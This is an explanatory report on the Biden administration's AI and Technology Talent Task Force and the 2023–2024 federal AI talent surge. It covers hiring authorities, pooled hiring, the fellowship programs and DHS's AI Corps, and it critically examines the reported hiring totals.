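# The US AI and Technology Talent Task Force and the Federal AI Talent Surge

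## What the task force was asked to do

President Joe Biden created the AI and Technology Talent Task Force, an interagency body, in October 2023 to bring people with expertise in artificial intelligence into the US government quickly. It coordinated a recruitment campaign called the National AI Talent Surge. Agencies hired more than 250 AI practitioners in the campaign's first year, according to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM, 2024). The surge ended with Biden's presidency. President Donald Trump revoked the order behind it after returning to office in January 2025, which Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* describes as his first action on AI. Bennett's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, published in TIME, reported that the new administration soon pushed out most of the recruits. Angelica Quirarte, who had helped hire them, estimated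 that about a tenth remained. By December 2025 the government was looking for technologists again, through a program called the US Tech Force. Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025) interpreted the program as an attempt to replace the expertise lost to Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency.

### Why the government found it hard to hire

The AI and Tech Talent Task Force told Biden in its report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), that federal salaries for technical roles cannot match private ones. Ho (2024), a Stanford law professor, wrote in The Washington Post that under 1 percent of AI-specialist PhDs go into public service, and warned that the surge might turn out to be a "talent blip."

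Then there was the wait. An average federal hire took 101.2 days in fiscal year 2023, four days longer than two years before, according to FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) splits the average into 55 days from the manager's request to the candidate's acceptance and another 46 until the first day of work. A software engineer with a private offer in hand has to sit through most of both. (OPM has since brought the figure down to 87 days, and in OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* still called the process broken.)

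Most of the delay comes from the ordinary competitive procedure. When an agency wants someone to test machine-learning models, its personnel office first has to classify the job. It assigns the job to a series, which is a numbered occupation such as 2210 for IT specialists or 1550 for computer scientists, and to a grade on the General Schedule, the 15-grade pay scale that covers most white-collar federal employees. This step is already awkward for AI work, which OPM found spread across nearly 30 series, according to Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce by 2025* (2024). Two agencies could therefore advertise much the same job under different titles.

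The office then posts an announcement and collects applications. JD Supra's *How Hiring Works* (2023) lists the next three stages as assessment, certification and selection. In the assessment, personnel staff screen out applicants who lack the minimum qualifications and rate the rest. Under category rating, they sort people into groups such as "best qualified" and "well qualified" and put eligible veterans at the top of their group, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government Employment* explains. The evidence behind the rating is weak when it comes only from applicants' own answers to a questionnaire, which are a poor way to tell an experienced machine-learning engineer from a confident applicant. According to the Federation of American Scientists' map, 90 percent of open, competitive announcements relied solely on such answers.

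At the certification stage, the personnel office uses the ratings to compile a certificate of eligibles, the list of candidates it sends to the hiring manager. The manager interviews candidates and chooses from that list. Under the rules set out in *Rule of Many Part 2* (2025), passing over a veteran in favor of a non-veteran requires a written justification and, in some cases, OPM's approval. The chosen candidate receives a tentative offer, goes through a security check, and then receives the formal offer. If nobody on the certificate can do the job, the agency has wasted weeks. The Federation of American Scientists identifies inadequate certificates as a common failure in the process.

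### Earlier attempts

Biden's staff could build on existing programs that brought technologists into government. The US Digital Service (USDS), founded in August 2014 inside the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), recruited senior engineers and designers and sent them to help agencies with troubled public services. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property, purchasing and shared technology for the rest of the government, housed several similar efforts. Its office 18F built digital services with other agencies. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program placed senior technologists in agencies for a year, and the newer US Digital Corps took people early in their careers for two years, with a permanent job at the end. The Federal Times opinion article *Can the US government compete for the world’s best AI talent* (2024) credited such programs with giving people from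 Silicon Valley a fast way into the federal bureaucracy. But the programs were small. USDS had a little over 200 staff in 2024, in a federal workforce of 2.2 million.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an expert panel set up by Congress that delivered its final report in 2021, proposed a much larger plan, mainly for defense and intelligence agencies. The chapter summarized as NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government* called for departments to create digital corps, modeled on the Army's Medical Corps, with their own rules for promotion and training. It also called for a civilian reserve whose members would work at least 38 days a year, a degree-granting academy for government technologists, and new job series in software development, data science and AI.

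The commission agreed with the usual view that pay and slow hiring were real obstacles, but it thought the biggest obstacle was the perception, "and too often the reality," that technologists in government could not do meaningful work with modern tools. If that is right, faster hiring brings people in without giving them much reason to stay.

Congress had meanwhile passed two smaller laws. Under the AI in Government Act of 2020, OPM used surveys, focus groups and consultations with practitioners in the agencies to identify the skills AI jobs require. The AI Training Act of 2022 covered training for existing federal employees, beginning with those who buy technology. Neither law created a way to hire large numbers of AI specialists.

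### Section 10.2 and its deadlines

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30. It contained more than 100 requirements for federal agencies, many of which needed staff the agencies did not have. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, recalled that the talent provisions were among the things Biden asked about most as he went through the text.

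Section 10.2 set out the task force's purpose, which was to "accelerate and track" the hiring of AI and AI-enabling talent. The latter includes people such as lawyers and product managers whose work affects how an AI project turns out. Besides reporting to the president, the task force was to share good hiring practices, help the fellowship programs and agency personnel teams place people where there were gaps, and convene a forum for AI staff across agencies. It had no posts of its own to fill. Agencies still did the hiring, and the Performance.gov Team's *Hiring Tech Talent to Promote Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2024) accordingly described the task force as advising them.

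Most of the tasks with deadlines were assigned to others rather than to the task force. Direct hire authority lets an agency hire any qualified applicant after public notice, without ranking candidates or applying veterans' preference. Pooled hiring uses one announcement and one assessment to fill similar jobs at several agencies.

| Deadline | Responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days (December 14, 2023) | Directors of OSTP and OMB | Identify priority mission areas, the types of talent most needed and faster hiring routes |
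| 45 days | White House Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy | Convene the task force |
| 45 days | USDS, the two GSA fellowship programs, OPM and agency talent programs | Draw up recruitment plans and begin to carry them out |
| 60 days (December 29, 2023) | OPM | Review the need for direct hire authority and other flexibilities, and grant the authority where appropriate; consider allowing temporary appointments outside the competitive procedure |
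| 90 days (January 28, 2024) | OPM | Coordinate a pooled hiring action for AI talent |
| 120 days (February 27, 2024) | OPM | Issue guidance on existing pay flexibilities and incentives |
| 180 days (April 27, 2024) | Task force | Report to the president, with recommendations |
| 180 days | OPM | Set policy on skills-based hiring; form a working group of personnel staff and technical recruiters; review the skills required of senior executives and civil engineers |
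| 180 days | Secretary of Defense | Report on gaps in defense AI talent, including obstacles to hiring certain noncitizens |
| 365 days (October 29, 2024) | OPM | Put new qualifications for senior executives into effect, as appropriate |

OSTP is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Some duties had no deadline. For example, agencies were to use every hiring authority they already had and include AI staffing in their budgets.

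Nearly all of the list concerns the speed and method of hiring, which were only some of the obstacles. On pay, OPM could only explain incentives that the law already allowed. Only Congress could raise the limits, so OPM sent it a proposal. The tools that NSCAI had ranked above pay came under section 10.1, where Biden discouraged agencies from imposing blanket bans on generative AI. Section 10.2 contained no hiring target, so nobody could later judge the surge against a number set by the president.

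Agencies met the early deadlines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined 13 requirements due by the end of March 2024, seven of them from section 10.2. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rated all 13 fully implemented. OPM issued its memorandum on hiring authorities on December 29 and its pay guidance on February 27, each on the last day allowed, and the task force dated its report April 26, a day early. The rating did not cover whether agencies hired suitable people. GAO had picked requirements with clear deliverables and checked whether each agency could document that it had met them. OPM authorized temporary appointments, for example, but it was only required to "consider" them and would have met that requirement even if it had decided against them.

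Section 5.1 of the same order dealt with visas for foreign AI specialists. This was a separate effort to attract talent to the country as a whole rather than to staff the federal government. The two efforts are easy to confuse. FedScoop, for example, presented the immigration pathways on the administration's AI website as ways for foreign nationals to bring their knowledge to the federal government.

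### Who ran it

The Assistant to the President and Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy, at the time Bruce Reed, was to convene the task force in coordination with the directors of OSTP and OMB and in consultation with the National Cyber Director. Its members were the director of OPM, the head of GSA's Technology Transformation Services, the president's personnel office, and representatives of the councils of chief human capital officers, chief data officers and, once that council existed, chief AI officers.

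The AI and Tech Talent Task Force named the deputy chief of staff, OSTP and OMB as its conveners. Some descriptions wrongly list OPM and USDS as leaders alongside OSTP. OPM described itself as "one of the agency representatives," but the confusion is understandable, since it had more tasks with deadlines than anyone else and announced in the same release that it had "launched" the surge. USDS served as a recruiting channel. It published *A call to service for AI talent in the federal government*, took in applications and hired for its own teams. The task force's list of members does not include USDS, but its people may well have taken part, since it belonged to OMB and the order also provided for members from "appropriate agency technology talent programs."

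Three officials below Reed appear most often in connection with the work. Kiran Ahuja was a member because she directed OPM, which she did through every deadline up to the 180-day mark. She left in May 2024, and her deputy, Rob Shriver, became acting director (Government Executive, *Shriver assumes acting OPM director role*, 2024). Deirdre Mulligan was Principal Deputy US Chief Technology Officer at OSTP and directed the National AI Initiative Office there. In a post on the White House website, she invited outside organizations to tell OSTP what they were doing to encourage technologists to enter public service.

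Quirarte arrived in early 2024, when the task force was already at work. Nextgov/FCW's *Announcing the 2025 Federal 100* (2025) gives her title as Senior Advisor for Talent Strategy and Service Delivery at OMB. After years in California's state government, she had organized Tech to Gov, a nonprofit effort that brought hundreds of technologists into state and federal jobs.

The task force first met on November 17, 2023, eighteen days after Biden signed the order and nearly four weeks before the deadline. Officials told GAO that the group met weekly at first, then monthly from February 2024, around the end of the first set of deadlines.

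OSTP and OMB chose three priority areas for the new staff. One was using AI in government services, from assessing an idea to piloting and launching it. Another was regulatory capacity, meaning people who could write and enforce AI rules to protect rights, safety and privacy. The third was research and development, where the government needed staff to build infrastructure and oversee the work it funds. The two offices also drew up narrower categories of work, starting with the tasks in the order, and the agencies concerned had approved them by December 12, 2023. The skills they listed as most urgent included testing and auditing AI models, building prototypes, and recruiting and managing the AI workforce.

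## How agencies recruited and hired AI specialists

### Finding applicants

In October 2023, USDS and OSTP set up ai.gov/apply as a single web address for would-be recruits. Officials told GAO that by February 2024 it had sent about 2,300 applications to four programs: USDS, the Presidential Innovation Fellows, the US Digital Corps and xD, an emerging-technology team at the Census Bureau. The page, titled *Join the National AI Talent Surge*, was a directory with links to those programs, to specialist teams at the Defense and Homeland Security departments, and to USAJOBS, the general federal job site.

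Newcomers could use the page without knowing which agency did what, but it could only offer what was open. In one version, three of the four programs were closed until their next annual round, which left USDS, the two departmental teams and the ordinary USAJOBS listings. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force was dissatisfied with the USAJOBS listings and recommended plainer job descriptions. It also wanted OPM to find out whether its special search pages for technology jobs were worth the money.

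Many people applied directly. The two GSA fellowship programs received more than 2,500 applications for AI and AI-enabling roles in the two weeks after Biden signed the order, more than the page had sent to all four programs by February. Many applicants were not AI specialists, though. Of USDS's 3,109 new applicants, 507 had AI or AI-enabling expertise.

Job fairs let applicants talk to someone, which helped because many technologists wanted to join the government but could not understand the job descriptions or were put off by the long process, according to Jennifer Anastasoff in Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts*. Anastasoff helped found USDS and later co-founded the nonprofit Tech Talent Project. As technology companies laid off staff in 2023, her organization led a coalition that ran virtual fairs under the name Tech to Gov. Tech Talent Project's *Tech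 to Gov* lists 13 founding partners, including the Volcker Alliance, the Partnership for Public Service and the Horizon Institute for Public Service. By late 2024 OPM was hosting the fairs under a contract with the Tech Talent Project and the Volcker Alliance.

The autumn 2023 fair took place on October 24 and was full in advance, according to Tech to Gov's *National Forum and Job Fair*, so the order Biden signed six days later did not contribute to its success. The task force still included the fair in its account of the surge, reporting that 32 federal agencies had promoted about 100 roles to 4,500 prospective applicants and made over a hundred hires as a result. But Government Executive put combined attendance at the first four fairs at just under 4,700. The 4,500 probably included many people who signed up but did not attend.

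The Tech to Gov job fair on April 18, 2024 was for people with AI or AI-enabling experience. OPM counted more than 1,700 registrations, and over 800 candidates met with 21 agencies, according to Volcker Alliance's *Tech to Gov Job Fair Draws Over 800 Candidates*. The agencies could search more than 1,000 resumes for the next six months. For the October 31 fair, over 2,000 people registered and nearly 3,400 more joined a waitlist, according to Tech to Gov's *Federal Tech Hiring Initiative Sees Record-Breaking Demand with Nearly 4,700 Technologists* (2024). Recruiters from 30 agencies held over 3,000 one-on-one conversations. For both fairs, OPM and the organizers reported conversations rather than hires. The next spring, Volcker Alliance's *Gov to Gov Virtual Hiring Forum + Job Fair* (2025) was instead for technologists leaving federal service for state and local government.

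### Choosing a legal route

Some agencies made tentative offers during the fairs, which is hardly possible if personnel staff must first rate and rank every applicant. OPM's memorandum of December 29, 2023 let agencies skip that step by using direct hire authority for AI jobs or by making temporary appointments under Schedule A, which lies outside the competitive service. Agencies could also use an older direct hire authority for science and engineering jobs.

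| Route | Who could be hired | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hire for AI, issued December 2023 | IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers, and management and program analysts doing AI work, GS-9 to GS-15 | Permanent or temporary posts; authority ends December 31, 2028, unless OPM ends it sooner |
| Direct hire for science and engineering, issued 2018 | Data scientists, operations researchers, statisticians and others, GS-11 to GS-15 | The same |
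| Schedule A, authorized December 2023 | Temporary staff supporting work under the order, but not in technical AI jobs | One year, with one extension of a year |

The task force described the AI authority as also covering data scientists and operations researchers, but OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* places both under the older authority. It also requires program analysts' work to involve designing and developing AI systems, so an analyst who wrote an agency's AI policy but did not build AI systems would not qualify.

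Direct hire shortens only the middle of the process. An agency still has to classify the job, advertise it, give displaced federal employees priority and check the successful candidate's background, so the average 46-day wait after acceptance remains.

A less obvious drawback was that OPM told agencies not to rank qualified applicants further and to select them roughly in the order they applied. If 200 people meet the requirements for a machine-learning job, the manager is supposed to take one of the early applicants, even if the best engineer applied last. The agency therefore has to do all its sorting when it decides who is qualified, and loosely written requirements will let too many people through.

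Agencies could use the Schedule A route to hire people to help carry out the order. OPM explicitly excluded technical AI jobs and capped the appointments at two years, according to Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024). An agency might use it to hire someone to coordinate its new AI reporting duties, for example, but not an engineer to build a model.

Four months later, however, the task force told Biden that agencies could fill these positions for up to four years. The list of OPM memoranda kept by the CHCO Council, the body for agencies' personnel chiefs, shows no change to the rule up to May 1, 2024, and GAO cited only the December memorandum in September 2024. The task force may have made a mistake, perhaps by confusing these positions with fellowships such as xD's, which last up to four years. The discrepancy, which remains unresolved, would have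 mattered to an applicant deciding whether to give up a permanent job.

### Deciding who is qualified

USDS had been working since about 2019 on a better way to decide who is qualified. Its Subject Matter Expert Qualification Assessment (SME-QA) gives much of that task to people who do the work themselves. For a data science job, data scientists meet with personnel staff to agree on what a new hire must be able to do, then design assessments to test for it. Applicants send a resume of at most three pages, and the experts review each one independently. Those who pass go on to a structured interview, a coding exercise or a written test, also run by data scientists, while personnel staff make sure the process follows the merit rules. Applicants can no longer qualify just by rating themselves as experts on a questionnaire.

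The drawback is that data scientists must take time from their own work to read resumes, and a small agency may have no data scientists to spare. In pooled hiring, several agencies share the work by lending experts to the same assessment. Everyone who passes goes onto a shared certificate, from which the participating agencies, and later others, can hire. Amy Paris, a product manager at USDS, called pooled hiring "a heavy lift" in FedScoop's *USDS pilot to hire data scientists at 10 agencies closed*, but thought it far better than having each agency run its own search.

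The government had tried the combination before the surge, in a pilot to hire data scientists. USDS, OPM and the Federal CDO Council, which represents agencies' chief data officers, began the pilot in August 2020. Ten agencies offered just over 60 openings at GS-13 and GS-14, and 23 experts developed the assessment. The job announcement opened on January 11, 2021, and closed in less than 48 hours because it reached its limit of 500 applicants. U.S. Digital Service's *Government-wide hiring* gives the final count as 513. By March the experts had found just over 100 of the applicants qualified, and two months later 29 had accepted jobs.

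The CDO Council was pleased with the result, especially the surplus of qualified people, whom other agencies could hire until spring 2022. The assessment seems to have been selective. But although the agencies had more qualified candidates than openings, they had filled fewer than half of the openings after two months. Hiring was also slow. The first recruits were due to start around June, about five months after applying, when the average federal hire took about 97 days. The applicant limit protected the experts' time but shut out anyone who heard about the jobs on the third day or later.

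USDS also learned that agencies meant different things by "data scientist." Some needed an analyst to describe their data, while others needed a machine learning specialist or an engineer to build data pipelines. A shared list of candidates for one of these roles is of little use to an agency that needs to fill another.

OPM ran another pooled hiring action for data scientists in January 2024, as part of the surge. Ten experts from nine agencies met to define the job, according to GAO. They settled on a permanent GS-14 post that agencies would fill by direct hire. OPM's *Cross-Government Hiring* lists three requirements: writing code that uses or creates machine-learning models, drawing insights from data with a range of tools, and working with stakeholders to turn their needs into a usable product.

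Experts reviewed the resumes against these requirements, and applicants completed a questionnaire and submitted college transcripts. OPM did not include an interview or a coding exercise, so the screening was lighter than SME-QA can be. Applicants also needed either a relevant degree or at least 30 semester hours of relevant courses plus experience. This excluded entirely self-taught engineers, although Biden's order had called for skills-based hiring to open such jobs to people with nontraditional academic backgrounds.

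To use the resulting list, an agency needed a funded vacancy, a job description in the right series and grade, and a personnel specialist trained to coordinate shared certificates. A manager or expert then had to certify that all three kinds of experience were important for the job and necessary from the first day, so an agency willing to teach a strong programmer how to deal with stakeholders could not take part. OPM expected to issue the certificates in April 2024. Neither OPM nor GAO reported the number of selections, so it is unclear how many data scientists agencies hired this way.

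Shared lists can work on a large scale within one department. The Department of Health and Human Services, excluding the Food and Drug Administration, made 11,922 hires from them between 2020 and 2023, according to Federal News Network's *Trustworthy AI in the workforce* (2024). Across departments, coordination usually ends with the shared certificate, a former OMB official argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*. Each agency then holds its own interviews and makes its own offers, if any, and some candidates' eligibility expires before anyone contacts them.

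The article gives several reasons. Agencies distrust screening they did not run. OPM requires them to check that the original criteria suit their own vacancy, and some screen every candidate again. Many hiring managers never hear that a list exists, and the software they use to start a new vacancy does not alert them to one. Others cannot see the candidates until someone grants them access.

The proposed remedy is to pool the later stages as well. Agencies would commit funded positions before the announcement went out, interview on the same days, and make offers within 48 hours. The software would show managers any existing list before they could advertise again. Agencies that signed up but hired nobody would have to publicly explain why to the President's Management Council.

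This is an insider's diagnosis and contains few figures on how often pooled actions fail, but it fits the 2021 pilot, where agencies were slow to hire people their own experts had already approved. The remedy may suit AI jobs less well, because it is recommended mainly for surges and for jobs that agencies fill by the dozen, such as personnel specialists. An agency looking for one person to audit its models would gain less from a shared interview day.

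### Defining the job and setting the pay

The AI in Government Act let OPM either create a new job series for AI or update an existing one. NSCAI had wanted a new series, but OPM decided against it. *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* (Hinton, 2024) explained to personnel chiefs that AI work draws on several disciplines and occurs in many occupations. Instead of using a new series, agencies could add "Artificial Intelligence" in parentheses to an existing title if the employee did AI work most of the time. A job counted as AI work at a lower threshold, 25 percent of the employee's time.

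That kept the system flexible but did little for recruiting. In GovCIO Media's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent*, the director of the Homeland Security Department's AI Corps complained that the official title "IT specialist" means nothing to AI applicants.

OPM also told agencies which skills to look for. In July 2023 it identified 43 general and 14 technical competencies for AI work, and on April 29, 2024 it issued a validated competency model and guidance on skills-based hiring. Managers were meant to pick the competencies a job needed and test for them, instead of relying on degrees or past job titles. MeriTalk reported that OPM was also reviewing the requirements for IT specialists and planned to extend the approach in fiscal year 2025. The model and the classification guidance came out on the same day, six months into the surge, after agencies had already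 written the announcements for their first hires.

*Pay Flexibility, Incentive Pay, and Leave and Workforce Flexibility Programs* (Ahuja, 2024) listed the pay and benefits that agencies could already offer. The largest was the recruitment incentive, worth up to 25 percent of basic pay for each year a new employee agreed to stay, for up to four years. Someone earning $120,000 could receive as much as $120,000 over the four years. Agencies could also start a recruit at step 10 of a grade instead of step 1, repay up to $10,000 of student loans a year to a maximum of $60,000, and count private-sector experience toward annual leave. Ahuja encouraged agencies to combine these offers. The recruitment incentive was easier to justify for jobs covered by direct hire authority, because agencies needed no further evidence that those jobs were hard to fill.

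Agencies needed OPM's approval to double the incentive limit to 50 percent, set special pay rates for a whole occupation, or raise the salary of a post requiring exceptional expertise as high as a cabinet secretary's.

The memorandum could not provide money, so agencies had to fund any incentives from their existing budgets. OPM sent Congress a proposal to raise the legal limits on special rates, pay for critical posts and student loan repayments, and to add new payments for scarce skills and on-call work.

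The British government used pay more directly to attract specialists. Its AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023 and since renamed the AI Security Institute, recruited for its own team and added a technical allowance to ordinary civil service salaries. It advertised total pay of up to about £145,000 for senior specialists.

### Training the existing staff

Agencies could also train their existing staff. USDS, OPM and OMB started with a four-month pilot program that taught recruiters how to hire technical staff. OPM also ran 14 sessions on the fundamentals of AI, which reached nearly 18,000 employees, supervisors and senior executives at more than 100 agencies.

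The 14 sessions were meant to prepare people to discuss AI, ask informed questions and use the tools their agencies had approved. A manager buying an AI system needs at least those skills, and the sessions were far easier to arrange than thousands of hires. But they will not enable a manager to test the system for errors or bias, and they reached less than 1 percent of the federal workforce. Some attendees may also have had little chance to practice. More than half of the 161 employees the task force surveyed at 36 agencies had no access to generative AI tools at work or did not know of any.

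## Where the hires went and how they were counted

By March 31, 2024, five months after Biden signed the order, federal agencies had hired at least 172 people into AI and AI-enabling roles. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force published that figure in its April report, along with a breakdown by hiring route and a plan through September 2025.

| Hiring route | Change in AI applicants | Hired by March 31, 2024 | Planned, April to August 2024 | Planned, September 2024 to September 2025 |
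|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | 2,325% | 1 | 7 | To be determined |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 604% | 21 | 13 | To be determined |
| US Digital Corps | 176% | 0 | 52 | To be determined |
| Agencies' own hiring | about 200% | 150+ | None listed | 500+ |
| Total | about 288% | 172+ | 72+ | 500+ |

The three hiring columns add up to about 744 people. Agencies' own hiring accounts for 650 of them, and the task force published much less about those jobs than about the fellowships. The applicant figures are rough. For agencies, the table shows applications rising about 200 percent, but elsewhere in the report the task force wrote that they had doubled, a 100 percent increase.

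### The fellows and the US Digital Service

Of the first 172 hires, 21 were Presidential Innovation Fellows, who began their year at 14 agencies in March 2024. The task force counted all 21 as AI or AI-enabling. But in *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI*, GSA described the class as having "a broader technology focus" and promised a separate AI class for the summer. One of the 21 was a user experience strategist assigned to nutrition programs. Her job could fit the government's category if it affected how an AI project turned out, but GSA's description of it did not mention AI.

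The AI class started in June with 11 fellows, two fewer than planned. They went to eight agencies, with three at the Justice Department and two at Defense, according to GSA's *Presidential Innovation Fellows launches first cohort focused exclusively on Artificial Intelligence*. The fellow at the Energy Department was to work on AI tools that speed up permits for clean energy projects. Another project was about using AI to widen access to justice without harming consumers.

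The table shows zero for the US Digital Corps because its next class did not start until August. GSA then welcomed 70 early-career fellows, more than 40 of whom would focus on AI-related projects (GSA, 2024). The task force had expected 80 fellows, 52 of them in AI or AI-enabling roles. Some of the new fellows were to help the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use AI in border security, airport security and disaster recovery.

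USDS had made one AI hire by the end of March and expected seven more by August. Its existing staff probably mattered more to agencies' AI work than these recruits. Existing staff helped the Department of Veterans Affairs hire AI specialists, for instance, and they set up three generative AI pilots at DHS.

The task force also separated AI specialists from people in supporting roles in the two fellowship programs. It expected 114 new fellows in 2024, of whom 35 would be "AI-specific" and 51 "AI-enabling." Government Executive reported that about 75 percent of the 114 worked on AI, which is correct only if the figure includes both groups. The AI-specific fellows alone made up 31 percent. The task force did not publish a similar split for agencies' own hires, so the number of engineers and data scientists among them is unknown.

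### The AI Corps at Homeland Security

DHS made the most visible attempt to build a new team. On a trip to Silicon Valley in February 2024, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced the AI Corps, with a target of 50 people. The department modeled it on USDS, as a central group of specialists that its components could call on. The department's chief information officer, Eric Hysen, had helped found USDS.

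Published counts of the DHS AI Corps differ partly because officials counted people at different stages of hiring. Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* (2024) reported 10 hires on June 25. The next day, seven people had started work and another 19 were onboarding, according to *Testimony of Eric Hysen* (Hysen, 2024). The department had received more than 6,000 applications. It announced a first cohort of 15 in late July, and by the end of October more than 30 members had started, about 60 percent of the target.

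Members worked with the department's Supply Chain Resilience Center on using AI to forecast how supply disruptions would affect public safety. They also looked at how generative AI could help investigators pursue fentanyl traffickers and people who exploit children. The corps included product managers and designers as well as machine-learning specialists. Some members came from elsewhere in government, so a new hire at DHS could mean that another agency had lost an employee.

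### Agencies, Chief AI Officers and the AI Safety Institute

More than 15 agencies had brought in at least one AI or AI-enabling employee by the April report. The new staff wrote policy on the government's use of AI, worked on plans to use AI for permitting and the electrical grid, and advised on AI investments. Agencies used direct hire authority in only about 30 percent of their announcements for such jobs, although OPM had promoted it as the fast way to hire.

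OMB created further demand on March 28, 2024, when it issued memorandum M-24-10, its policy on how agencies should govern and use AI. The memo required every agency to designate a Chief AI Officer to coordinate its use of AI and manage the risks. OPM reviewed 24 large agencies in 2024 and found that most were focusing their AI recruitment on this post and on a core staff for governance, risk management and infrastructure.

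An agency could comply with the memorandum without hiring anyone, by naming an existing executive as its chief AI officer. Hysen, for example, was both chief information officer and chief AI officer at DHS. The administration had listed 57 chief AI officers on ai.gov by the end of June. David Mathison, the founder of a conference for chief AI officers, said in Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far* that many of them already held another executive post, such as chief information officer or chief data officer, and that five were serving in an acting role. He doubted that agencies could attract experienced people from outside, since the officers' counterparts in technology and finance earned $600,000 to $1.2 million.

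The US AI Safety Institute needed more specialized people to test advanced AI models and write guidance on their risks. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described her staff as an "interdisciplinary team" in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*. According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Paul Christiano became head of AI safety, and others took charge of strategy, operations and international work. By October 2024 the institute had signed agreements with two leading AI developers and begun testing major models before their release. The task force's table has no separate line for the institute, so any institute hires the task force counted are included in the agencies'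 150.

Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, made the institute the government's center for testing advanced models. It also pushed the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI, which gave them more reason to compete for the same specialists.

### Checking the totals against the plan

The first public target was much lower than the April plan. The administration committed to hiring 100 AI professionals by summer 2024, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance* (2024), published on March 28. The task force counted at least 172 hires as of March 31, so agencies had almost certainly passed the target before the White House announced it. Perhaps the 100 referred only to USDS and the fellowship programs, which expected to make 94 hires between them.

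The figure of 94 includes 22 people the programs had already hired, who are also part of the 172. The plan for August was therefore 172 plus 72, or 244. Adding all 94 to the 172 gives 266 and counts 22 people twice. The task force wrote that the programs were "on track to bring in 94 by the summer" right after saying that agencies had already hired more than 150 people, so Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024) presented all 94 as hires still to come. Nextgov/FCW's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going* correctly described the 94 as a total for the period from the previous fall to the end of summer.

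The White House reported more than 200 hires on July 26 and more than 250 at the end of October, on the order's first anniversary. Agencies had thus roughly reached the total of 244 planned for August, perhaps two months late. But the plan for April to August listed only the fellowship programs and USDS, so hiring by other agencies should have pushed the total well above 244.

The programs with published numbers can account for nearly all the growth after March. Adding the 11 AI fellows and the first 15 members of the DHS corps to the original 172 gives 198, close to the July figure. By the end of October, the corps had at least 30 members and more than 40 Digital Corps fellows had begun AI-related work, which brings the sum to 253. That leaves almost none of the reported "over 250" hires for other agencies over seven months, although agencies had reported at least 150 hires in the first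 five. Either their hiring slowed sharply or the true total was well above 250. The published figures are all minimums, so they can't show which.

In July, Federal News Network reported that the administration was "nearly halfway" to its goal of 500 hires. This compared the 200 people hired since October 2023 with a plan for 500 additional hires, most or all of whom agencies intended to recruit later. The 200 should be compared with the whole plan of about 744 hires, of which they made up 27 percent. By the end of October, agencies had made about a third of the planned hires. To finish on time, they would have had to hire about 45 people a month for the next 11 months, more than twice their average during the first year.

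### What the count could not show

Agencies reported their own hires, and many were still learning how to identify AI staff. Only six of the 24 agencies in OPM's reviews had included AI in their workforce planning, and another ten were working on it. Most were still trying to find out which of their existing employees had AI or AI-enabling skills. Such an agency can list its new hires but may struggle to tell how much they add to its AI workforce.

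It is also hard to tell how many of the hires resulted from the surge. The task force counted everyone hired into an AI or AI-enabling role after October 30, 2023. The average federal hire took more than three months, so some of the people who started that winter must have applied before Biden signed the order. Agencies had been recruiting for AI jobs for years. The National Science Foundation found about 1,000 AI-focused federal job postings a year in data from before the order. Nobody published an estimate of how many of the 250 people would have been hired without the surge.

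The administration did not publish figures on how long the recruits stayed or how well they performed. GSA reported that 95 percent of graduates of the Digital Corps' first class had remained in government, but those fellows joined in 2022, and the figure leaves out anyone who quit before graduating.

GAO's favorable audit does not establish how many people were hired, because none of the 13 requirements it checked called for a certain number of hires. GAO was judging preparation when it concluded that the government was "better positioned" to expand its AI workforce.

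Denise Zheng, chief AI officer at the contractor Accenture Federal Services, told Government Executive that 200 hires was impressive when technology companies, drug companies and universities were competing for the same people. Pat Tamburrino, a former Defense Department personnel chief, thought the more important achievement was that OPM and the task force had made it easier for agencies to hire in the future. His argument depends on agencies continuing to use the new methods, which the first-year totals can't measure.

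The task force left the Defense Department's much larger hiring plans out of its table and reported them in a note beneath it. The department planned to hire more than 2,500 AI and AI-enabling people by fiscal year 2024 and more than 9,000 by fiscal year 2025. Federal News Network treated these as separate annual figures, but the wording could also mean that the 9,000 includes the 2,500.

On either reading, the numbers are hard to believe if they refer to AI specialists. NSF estimated that the entire federal government had at least 10,000 employees who worked with AI or had AI skills. If that workforce doubled in five years, as in NSF's faster growth scenario, agencies would need 2,300 to 3,400 new AI workers in 2028. Defense alone was planning to hire several times as many, and sooner. It may have been using a much broader definition, or agencies may have been counting existing jobs that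 would now involve some AI. GAO had found in December 2023 that the Defense Department had not fully defined its AI workforce, assigned anyone to finish the definition or set a timeline. The department had not carried out GAO's recommendations on this by August 2024.

### What agencies still lacked

Agencies told the task force that they needed more than 350 AI professionals beyond the 500 they planned to hire. Even if they had made every planned hire, they would have met only about 60 percent of the need they had identified.

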